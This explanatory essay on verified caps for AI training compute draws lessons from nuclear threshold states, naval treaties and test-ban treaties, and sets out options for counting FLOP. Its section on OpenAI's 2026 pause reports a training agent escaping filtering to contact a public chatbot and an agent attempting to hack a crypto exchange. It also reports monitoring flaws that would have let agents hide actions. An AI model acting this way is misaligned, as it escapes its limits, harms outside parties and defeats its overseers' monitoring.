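# Verified limits on AI training compute as an agreed stopping point between states

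## Nuclear threshold states and the missing weaponization step in AI

Verified limits on AI training compute are a proposed form of arms control in which states would agree on a ceiling for the computation that anyone under their jurisdiction may use to train an AI model. They would verify each other's compliance by inspecting data centers, tracking AI chips or building controls into the chips. No states have concluded such an agreement yet. The idea draws on nuclear arms control, where a state can acquire most of what it needs for a bomb, stop there, and let others verify that it has stopped.

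In arms control, a stopping point is a level of capability at which a state can halt, show others that it has halted, and have reason to stay. Nuclear technology more or less provides one, because a state that has fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb) must still turn it into a weapon, and a power plant needs none of that work. Advanced AI may pass from civilian to military use without a comparable weaponization step. An agreement would then have to create the stopping point, and it is unclear whether it could.

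### What a threshold state has left undone

*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) defines a threshold state as one that could have its first nuclear device roughly three to six months after deciding to build it. The paper distinguishes threshold status from nuclear latency, which is capability that accumulates as a by-product of peaceful programs, and from hedging, which is the deliberate creation of an option to build weapons. Most other writers use "latency" for the whole spectrum.

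A state needs much more than fissile material to have a usable nuclear arsenal. It needs a warhead that will set off a chain reaction on demand, a missile or aircraft to carry it, and a military organization with the command arrangements, doctrine and training to handle it. A threshold state typically has the material, or can make it fast, and has done some of the warhead work, but it hasn't yet manufactured the weapon's components. Levite and Dalton think a state that has made the cores and the other parts has arguably passed the threshold, even if it keeps the parts in separate buildings, as Pakistan reportedly did in the early 1990s.

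Japan has been able to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months. There is little public evidence that it plans to, though its government is reviewing the country's long-standing non-nuclear principles. Levite and Dalton's definition of a threshold state requires intent, so Japan is strictly a latent state, even though it could probably build a weapon as quickly as a threshold state could.

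Iran deliberately went further. It enriched uranium to 60 percent U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons-grade uranium is around 90 percent, and no other state without nuclear weapons was enriching to such levels. In 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared the program to a car whose gearbox and engine already existed as separate parts. Analysts usually express this closeness as breakout time, the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran rested on such a calculation. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said Iran's breakout time was probably one or two weeks.

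To tell whether a state has stopped, outsiders rely on inspectors for nuclear material and on intelligence services for weaponization. Enrichment and reprocessing need specialized plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether a state's declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete. Its routine mandate ends there, and Levite and Dalton point out that no international body is responsible for monitoring warhead design or delivery systems. Intelligence services have sometimes done this well. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States both discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, before South Africa had produced any highly enriched uranium. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer 2026) reports that in 2024 US and Israeli intelligence noticed Iranian scientists doing computer modeling, metallurgy and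 explosives work of the kind a bomb requires.

So even in the nuclear case, the line between having the material and having a bomb is blurry. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, but it doesn't define that phrase and it lets states withdraw at ninety days' notice, which gave them latitude they wanted when they signed.

### Whether the threshold is a safe place to stand

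Scholars have studied what a state gains by stopping short of building a nuclear weapon. Ariel Levite's article *Never Say Never Again* (2003), an early full treatment of hedging, argues that a state can hedge while giving up a weapons program, as well as while moving toward a weapon, if it keeps the ability to restart the program. Staying at the threshold can therefore be a form of restraint.

Later work disagrees about whether the position benefits a state, and Brewer sorts it into a skeptical camp and a more favorable one. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023), on the skeptical side, is about extracting concessions. A state far from a bomb can't make its threat to build one believable, while a state very close to one can't convince others that it will hold back after getting what it asked for. Volpe finds that bargaining works best in between, around the point where a state can produce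 fissile material. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Influence Without Arms* (2024), is more hopeful about deterrence. A state without weapons can threaten to build them if attacked, threaten to build and then use them, or leave enemies unsure whether it already has them. Fuhrmann expects this to work when the state can make fissile material, has a great deal at stake, and runs a program that isn't clearly meant for weapons.

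Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions between 2023 and 2025, which is why Brewer treats it as a test. For some months the threat seemed to work. Western diplomats held back from censuring Iran at the IAEA in March 2024, partly for fear that Tehran would respond by expanding the program. Then Israel weakened Iran's allied militias and air defenses. As the danger of attack grew, Iranian officials made fewer public threats to build a bomb, but quiet weaponization research continued. In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed the nuclear sites. A larger campaign that began in February 2026 aimed to topple the government. Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew, because the program was advanced enough to worry its enemies but still so vulnerable that they were tempted to attack.

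Iran is one case, and Brewer's account gives other causes for the attack, above all Iran's conventional weakness and a US president willing to approve it. Iran also kept advancing its program by adding centrifuges, enlarging its stockpile and exploring a cruder, faster bomb design. This weaponization work was a key factor in Israel's decision to attack. The record is much less discouraging for states that halted under a credible security guarantee. By Levite and Dalton's count, some thirty states explored nuclear weapons or a threshold capability between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most stopped short or turned back, several of them in return for American protection. Iran's case shows that the technical gap between threshold capability and a weapon doesn't by itself give a state a reason to stop at the threshold.

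Since the strikes, outsiders have also lost sight of most of Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA's last estimate of the uranium stockpile, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, and EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size or location. In September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says it will take inspectors back only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. As of mid-November they had not returned to any bombed site. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a further enrichment plant at Isfahan,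 which Iran declared the day before the bombing began and whose exact location the agency does not know.

Tehran has not settled whether to remain at the nuclear threshold. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026) describes a year of debate over the decades-old doctrine that the capability to build a bomb would deter enemies without the drawbacks of having one. Press TV's *Nuclear deterrence* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in a television interview that the leadership had made no new decision but was discussing whether to keep the pre-war doctrine. Press TV is Iranian state media and the article argues for a position, so the remark may be partly a signal to Washington. Iran may well still lack a weapon, but it can no longer show this and has less reason than before to stop short of one.

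### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text or other data in small pieces (tokens), measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas FLOP/s measures how fast hardware performs them.

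A common rule of thumb puts training at six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would then need about 10^26 FLOP. Specialized AI chips do this arithmetic in parallel, and one widely used chip, Nvidia's H100, serves as a yardstick. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one such chip, about 10^15 FLOP/s at peak. Large clusters might reach 40 percent of peak during training, so 100,000 H100s would finish the run in about 29 days:

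10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds

Chips in such numbers sit in large, fixed data centers that power and cool them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that these sites may increasingly draw the attention of adversaries who want to harm a rival. Iran's enrichment plants, which were also large and fixed, drew the same kind of attention.

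Running a finished model, called inference, can use the same chips as training but takes far less compute per use, roughly two FLOP per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from the trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, or two seconds of one H100's peak output.

Post-training comes between the main training run and everyday use. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and reward success, so that it follows instructions, reasons through problems, refuses certain requests or masters a specialty. Post-training used to take a small fraction of total compute, but its share has grown.

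### The argument that AI has no such gap

The first premise is that one general model serves civilian and military users alike. Ordinary power-plant uranium, enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, must be enriched much further before anyone can make a bomb from it, but a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) needs no equivalent step. An intelligence agency can use the same model to find flaws in other people's software that a company uses to find flaws in its own. It can also use a general model to translate intercepted messages, and an army can use one to plan the movement of supplies. Some narrow military systems are exceptions, such as a classifier for submarine noises, which learns from data that no civilian has and may be useless for anything else. But such systems usually need little compute, so a cap on training compute would hardly affect them. The premise looks sound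 for the large general models that a cap is meant to cover.

The next premise is that adapting such a model is quick and leaves little trace. A military user might connect it to classified data and to targeting or intelligence software, post-train it further, and remove its refusals of dangerous requests. All of this can happen on the same chips as civilian work. Unlike building a nuclear weapon, it requires no unusual metal or underground test shaft, and an observer outside the building would see nothing new.

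This argument depends on post-training staying small, which weakens it. If teaching a model a demanding military skill took months of trial and error on tens of thousands of chips, inspectors would at least have a large computation to look for. They would still have to tell it apart from a civilian developer's run teaching a model to write better code.

The last premise concerns continuity. Enrichment is a matter of degree too, and Iran climbed from under 5 percent to 20 and then to 60. But a fission bomb can't produce a nuclear explosion without a critical mass of suitable material, so both sides of a negotiation know roughly how much material a weapon requires. AI performance improves with more compute and better methods, and nobody has identified an amount of training at which a model becomes a weapon. Some skills do seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which is evidence against perfectly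 smooth progress. But this doesn't help much in choosing a limit, because negotiators can't set one just below a jump they can't predict.

Perhaps the most important further difference is that an AI model works as soon as its training ends, whereas Salehi's gearbox and engine do nothing until somebody builds the car. A model slightly worse than the best one also delivers most of the same benefits. A state that halted at some level of AI capability would therefore already be using what it had, rather than holding a dormant option, and its rivals would know that.

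If the premises hold, states have to exercise restraint before or during training, because no later step provides a buffer. The contrast with nuclear weapons is still one of degree. Levite and Dalton stress that experts have no agreed benchmark for the nuclear threshold either, and that estimates of a state's distance from it depend on who makes them.

### The reply from military integration

One objection to the argument above is that a model becomes a military capability only after armed forces have fitted it into targeting systems, secure networks and chains of command, tested it under conditions that resemble war, trained people to use it and rewritten doctrine around it. That takes years. The US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which applies machine learning to drone footage, in 2017 and was still extending the system to new users seven years later. On this view, adoption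 by the armed forces is AI's slow step between civilian capability and military use.

The reply is right about battlefield power, and it is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months in model quality would decide a war. It is less promising as a source of stopping points. Levite and Dalton's list of what a nuclear arsenal requires puts command and control, doctrine and training under militarization, separate from building the warhead. No international body monitors militarization in nuclear programs, and it would be no easier to monitor in AI. Outsiders may learn of a procurement contract or watch an exercise without finding out how much an army relies on a model.

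Armies also integrate AI while models are still being developed. An army that has spent five years building data links and habits around one model can replace it with a better one in far less time, so the delay shrinks after the first integration. Software that finds and exploits flaws in other software avoids most of this delay because it acts directly on networks and requires little new doctrine or retraining. A model that speeds up AI research can be used without any military integration.

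## What lets a limit serve as a stopping point others can see

AI does not seem to have a stopping point in either the technology itself or its slow adoption by armed forces, so states that want one would have to create it by agreement. A signed limit can serve as a stopping point if everyone can recognize the line, outsiders can observe whether a state has crossed it, it lies well short of the dangerous capability, crossing it is slow or costly, and each state gains more by staying behind it than by crossing.

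### Five conditions

A government has to know before it acts whether the act would break the limit, and it has to expect its rivals to agree. A ban on "dangerous" AI models would leave each government to judge its own models. A ceiling on something countable, such as tons, kilotons or arithmetic operations, leaves less to argue about if everyone counts the same way.

A state that stops at the limit gets few of the benefits if its rivals can't see that it has stopped. They will assume it is still building and keep building themselves, which leaves it little reason to stay stopped. Observers have to catch the breaches that matter, though not every breach, early enough to respond and without raising so many false alarms that honest states lose patience.

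Setting the limit below the dangerous level of compute gives other states time to respond to a breach. If inspectors take a month to notice a breach and governments take two more to agree on a response, a state that can get from the limit to the forbidden capability in six weeks will have it before they act. A lower limit allows more time to respond but also forbids more harmless activity.

Even a distant limit is fragile if a state can exceed it overnight at no expense, because its rivals would have to reassess that state every day. A slow or expensive breach requires budgets, buildings and people, all of which leave traces, so rivals may detect it even with mediocre monitoring.

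These conditions don't stop a government that wants the forbidden capability badly enough to pursue it even if others catch it. States therefore have to keep benefiting from restraint, whether through a rival's matching restraint, relief from sanctions or a promise of protection. The other conditions are still needed because much of the benefit comes from the rival's restraint, and a state can count on that only if it can see it.

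### Why an arbitrary number can hold

Any ceiling on AI training will look arbitrary, but Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why an arbitrary choice can still work. He asked people to call heads or tails, where they would win only if a partner they couldn't talk to made the same call. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. He also asked people where and when they would look for someone in New York if they had agreed only on the day to meet. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Heads is no better than tails, but each player expects the other to expect it. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point.

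He thought limits in war form in much the same way, with enemies stopping at a river or a line of latitude, or not using a weapon at all. Two enemies can settle on "no gas" without communicating, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

Negotiators can make a number conspicuous by agreeing on it in a treaty. A battleship of 35,000 tons is not very different from one of 36,000, but once five governments had agreed on 35,000, every admiralty knew which figure the others would watch. A small breach matters beyond its military value, because rivals of a state that has gone to 36,000 tons have no reason to expect it to stop at 37,000.

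A focal point lets states settle on the same limit if both sides want one. In Schelling's games the players win or lose together, but states in an arms race have partly opposed interests. A country that is ahead will want the limit just above the compute used to train its own best model, and a country that is behind will want it lower. Focal points explain why an arbitrary limit can last once states have accepted it, but they are much less useful for predicting whether states will accept one.

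### Promises, pauses, warnings and threats

Several other arrangements resemble a stopping point. One is a promise, which concerns future conduct and may come with no way to check it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, and then ran a very large secret biological weapons program.

A pause halts an activity for a while without fixing a level of capability. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the moratorium did nothing to limit preparations for new tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, only days after announcing the decision, and within two months it had exploded the largest bomb in history.

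Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, proposes a warning arrangement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any AI training run above an agreed size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to limit the size of its runs. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but easier to agree on, because it reduces surprise without requiring either side to stop. It still depends on both sides doubting that a lead would last, because a state that expects a decisive and permanent advantage from being first would not want to give notice.

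A state under a deterrent threat holds back because it fears what others would do to it. The threat doesn't require an agreement, but it can reinforce one. Without an agreement, it gives the state a reason to hide its work or protect it better, as Iran did at its enrichment sites, rather than to show that it has stopped.

### Battleships, test explosions and enriched uranium

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each and capped the total tonnage of each fleet. The treaty measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water, so that the extra fuel some navies needed to cross oceans didn't count toward the limit. Governments notified each other when they laid a keel and gave the ship's planned displacement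 and dimensions, but they had no right to inspect each other's ships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that states might prefer to forgo inspections because a battleship is easy to tell from a cargo vessel, and inspectors in a shipyard could learn secrets about other warships and merchant vessels.

Naval intelligence could count ships fairly well but could not measure their tonnage. Italy laid down the *Littorio* in 1934 as a 35,000-ton ship, but the finished ship displaced more than 40,000 tons. Navies also turned to ships that the treaty restricted less. They competed to build cruisers of 10,000 tons, the size above which a warship counted as a capital ship, and the United States and Japan converted unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers.

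Japan's navy resented an allowance three-fifths the size of the British and American ones, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed two years later. The limit had held for as long as Japan thought it worth keeping. In 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and concealed its size so well that the Allies learned the true figure only after the war. But the ship took four years to build, and such long building times gave the other powers some protection even when their intelligence failed.

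The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 had a narrower purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test any weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves recorded far away. The magnitude of the tremor rises with the logarithm of the yield:

magnitude ≈ *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

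The constant *a* depends on the rock, and seismic waves from the main Soviet test site lost less energy than waves from Nevada. If the offset was 0.35 of a magnitude unit and American analysts used the Nevada constant uncorrected, a Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like a test of about 440 kilotons. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations in the 1980s. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet record consistent with the limit, and that year each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty entered into force only after a new protocol in 1990 provided for on-site measurement of the larger tests, although both governments had said since 1976 that they would respect it.

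The treaty's limit of 150 kilotons was easy to recognize, but the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over whether one of them had exceeded it. They had expected some of this difficulty and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Neither country ever renounced the limit, though it no longer had any effect once the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The treaty is encouraging evidence that an arbitrary number can last, but it constrained the two countries only a little, since both could still develop most of the warheads they wanted.

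The 2015 nuclear deal required much more of Iran. For fifteen years, Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, weighed as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. That amount, enriched further, would provide perhaps a third of the material needed for one bomb. The stockpile limit and a cut in centrifuges were meant to keep Iran a year away from having enough material for a bomb. IAEA inspectors had daily access to the main enrichment plant, instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and cameras and seals on stored equipment.

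This was probably the best designed of the three limits in terms of recognition, observation and distance. Inspectors kept confirming that Iran was within both limits after the United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran waited a year, then in July 2019 exceeded the 300-kilogram limit on its stockpile and, within about a week, the 3.67 percent limit on enrichment, as it had announced it would. Good monitoring let everyone see each breach, so Iran could use the breaches as pressure. Iran reduced the inspectors' access in 2021 and declared the deal over in October 2025, after European governments had brought back UN sanctions. The agreement collapsed because staying within the limits no longer brought Iran the sanctions relief it had accepted them for.

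### Three inspections or seven

The most conspicuous limit is zero, and in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on it for nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. That summer they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

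Science could do little to settle the number of inspections, as an invented example shows. Suppose seismometers pick up 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would give them a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would give them a 55 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious sites first. Whether either chance is enough depends on how much five secret tests would matter and how much a cheating state would fear exposure. Daley argues that the choices of three and seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, made by governments that also saw inspectors as potential spies.

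People could also exploit the uncertainty. An explosion in a large underground cavity does send out weaker seismic waves. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheater could easily dig such a cavity in secret, while supporters stressed how hard this would be. Daley expects the same dispute over how large a secret AI training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably, and how soon.

The 1974 threshold avoided the problem by giving up the conspicuous line. A 150-kiloton explosion is far too large to be mistaken for an ordinary small earthquake, so states could detect one without visiting the site. Negotiators on AI face a similar choice. A high cap is easier to verify, because a very large training run is easier to see from outside than a small one, but it is also closer to whatever capability the parties fear.

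### When military and civilian uses look alike

The risk that inspectors will act as spies is central to Vaynman and Volpe's account of dual-use technology. They point out that almost every military technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why states limit some technologies and not others, and they argue that two other properties matter more.

One property is how easily an observer can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian one. This depends on what the two look like, whether they follow the same path of development, how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can be converts into the other. When the forms look alike, verification requires more information. The other is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and how cheaply they can extend it to new uses. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes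 secrets unrelated to the agreement. States need enough transparency to detect cheating but not so much that it makes them vulnerable, a trade-off that Andrew Coe and Vaynman had already modeled.

Long-range ballistic missiles are the easiest kind of weapon to limit because they are distinctive and have few uses. Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is isolated from the rest of the economy, so states can tolerate the intrusive inspections it requires. Ships and aircraft are widespread, so inspectors would see too much, but outsiders can usually identify a warship from a distance. Technologies that are widespread and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where verification requires inspections too intrusive for states to accept.

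Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies, from rifles to cyber weapons. States had failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in the dead zone, including drones and anti-satellite weapons. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are few cases and the ratings rest on historical judgment. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology decides the outcome, and the Iran deal supports their caution, since it dealt with the inspection problem but failed over politics.

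By these criteria, advanced AI looks like one of the least promising technologies for an agreed limit. It has no weaponization step, so its military form is hard to tell from its civilian one. It is also highly integrated, with more than a billion users and growing use in business and government, and its cost per task keeps falling.

Under a compute cap, observers need to know only whether a training run exceeded the limit, not whether the model is military. The nuclear powers took a similar approach in 1976, when a companion treaty applied the 150-kiloton limit to "peaceful" explosions for digging canals or storing gas, because no one could tell such a device from a weapon. The drawback is that a compute cap also restricts medical and commercial AI. Limiting peaceful nuclear explosions was tolerable because there was almost no demand for them. With AI, states would give up much more, so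 a cap weakens the last of the five conditions while strengthening the first two.

Verifying a limit can still expose a state to espionage. Daley places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Like silos, they are large and fixed in place, and they use a lot of power, but a single cluster may serve a company's customers, its researchers and an intelligence agency. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilize its computing power and how a leading laboratory organizes its work. Better analysis can increase this risk by letting a rival infer more from the same records. A state that fears this will restrict access, which will make its rival less certain and lead it to demand more access, adding to the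 first state's fear.

Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can check exactly what information leaves the building. This approach has not been proven to work against a determined intelligence service. If it does, AI inspections would become more like nuclear inspections, which are intrusive but tolerable.

### What a rival could have seen of OpenAI's pause

In September 2026 OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models for eleven days, a small test of how visible such a halt is. On 20 September an AI agent in a training run was practicing web searches on a stored copy of the internet. It found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other work on its most capable models until it had fixed the gap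 and tested its defenses by attacking them.

OpenAI made this public on 25 September in a technical report. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that the pause was the company's second in under three months. The earlier one began in late July and lasted two weeks, but OpenAI did not announce it until mid-August. Training resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement that BNN Bloomberg reported on 23 October in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

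A rival government would have had trouble establishing even what OpenAI had stopped. The report, as quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), listed training, evaluation and any use of the models that involved tools. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that "all inference" for these models had stopped, which is broader. Neither description gives a number, and OpenAI decides which of its models count as the most capable, so an outsider had no clear threshold to recognize.

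Satellites could not have confirmed a halt either. Heat and electricity use indicate how much computing a data center is doing but not its purpose, and OpenAI remained free to use the same chips for smaller models or for its customers. A drop in power use would therefore have been weak evidence of a halt, and steady use would have been no evidence against one. Outsiders sometimes notice what AI agents do on the internet. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce found signs of an OpenAI agent attempting to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. But a training run with no internet access leaves no such traces, so their absence would not have been evidence that training had stopped.

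Even reviewers whom a company invites inside may not verify everything it tells them. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards. BNN Bloomberg reports that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

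There are still fairly good reasons to believe the pause took place. OpenAI disclosed it together with an embarrassing failure, and its employees would probably have noticed if the company had been lying. This might satisfy a journalist, but a government planning its defense would want more evidence, because 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak for those eleven days would perform about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of the number needed for the trillion-parameter training run described earlier.

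OpenAI also had no reason to stay halted once it had repaired its defenses, and it could restart without building anything. It has since argued for something closer to a shared limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed thresholds, partly because a laboratory that holds back alone falls behind its competitors. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold. To check a halt at such a threshold, a rival state would need a list of the clusters involved and records from them that OpenAI could not alter.

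## What a cap on AI training would count, and where it would sit

A treaty would need a numerical limit, which OpenAI's pause lacked, and negotiators would first have to agree on what to measure. Most proposals limit the number of calculations in a single training run, and some also limit the speed of the hardware. One proposal from November 2026 would limit the share of a company's chips used to make AI more capable. A developer can stay within one of these limits while breaking another.

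### Five things to count

FLOP per training run is the usual choice, partly because the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token makes it easy to estimate:

C = 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations are the cost of running the model, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The other four or so go into tracing the error back through the model to work out how each parameter should change.

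DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high, so a treaty would have to specify which parameters count. It would also have to define an operation, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100, for example, handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to halt work toward superintelligence,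 meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task.

A treaty could limit post-training separately. Otherwise, a developer could substantially improve an existing model without starting a large new training run.

A cap could also limit the speed of a cluster in FLOP/s, which inspectors can work out from the chips in the building and the connections between them. Total compute is speed multiplied by time, so a developer under a speed limit could still reach a high total by training for longer. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and they calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

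A limit on each run has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't restrict the number of runs. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) of the research group Epoch AI expects that by the end of 2027 a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin will be able to complete more than 225 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If the limit were set just above that scale, all of those runs would be legal, and the developer could learn from each of them.

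Capping the number of chips a country may hold would narrow both gaps. Inspectors could count chips, as navies once counted battleships, without knowing what any chip was computing. A chip cap is also the bluntest option, because it restricts hospitals and software companies that only run finished models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware internationally, two of which include limits on chip production.

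The fifth possibility is to limit how much of its compute a developer devotes to research, whatever the size of any one run.

The trillion-parameter training run described earlier would use 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of a 10^27 limit per run. But it would break a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, because its 100,000 H100s have a combined peak ten times that high. The developer could obey both limits by using 10,000 H100s, but the run would then take about 290 days instead of 29.

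### What belongs in the total

Two governments could agree on the same FLOP limit and still count training compute differently. Scher and colleagues count any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, counts more broadly, including every computation that could have affected the finished model, going back to the last point at which a person significantly changed the input.

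The two methods differ most over distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters learns from a trillion tokens of text that two large models wrote. Training it takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If each large model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, Aguirre's method, which adds their compute to the small model's, gives a total just over 10^27. The small model would therefore be within Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 but over Aguirre's limit of 10^27.

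Aguirre's method is harder to evade but also harder to check, because an inspector would need the history of every model that contributed text, including other companies' models. The method also leaves out failed attempts that people chose to discard, so a developer could train ten models, keep the best and report a tenth of the compute.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. The model first produces attempts at a task, which is inference, and then learns from them. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens of attempts, the learning takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP and producing the attempts takes another 3 × 10^22. The developer stays within a post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP only if the attempts are not counted. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run but do not mention the attempts.

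### Where the proposals set the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals name a figure above which training would be illegal. The four are Scher and colleagues' draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path*, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years; and Aguirre's essay (mainly the chapter *How to not build AGI*). The last column of the table compares each ban's threshold with the largest known training run, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

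| Proposal | Banned | Allowed with a license, report or monitoring | Largest known run compared with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Runs above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Runs above 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 500 times the limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Runs above 10^25 FLOP | No figure | 50 times the limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s | Above 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | Half the limit |
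| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | Above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Half the limit |

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. A year later it was still the largest run for which Epoch AI had an estimate, probably because leading developers publish little about their newer models. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace the largest run would have passed 10^27 FLOP about five months after Grok 4, so a developer may well have crossed the highest of these limits already.

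MIRI's limit is the strictest because its researchers think nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. The limit of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below some near-frontier models of 2025 that MIRI considered safe, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. MIRI also expected an agreement to take a year or two to come into force. A 10^24 run cost around a million dollars in 2025, and better methods would have made a run of that size more capable by the time the agreement took effect.

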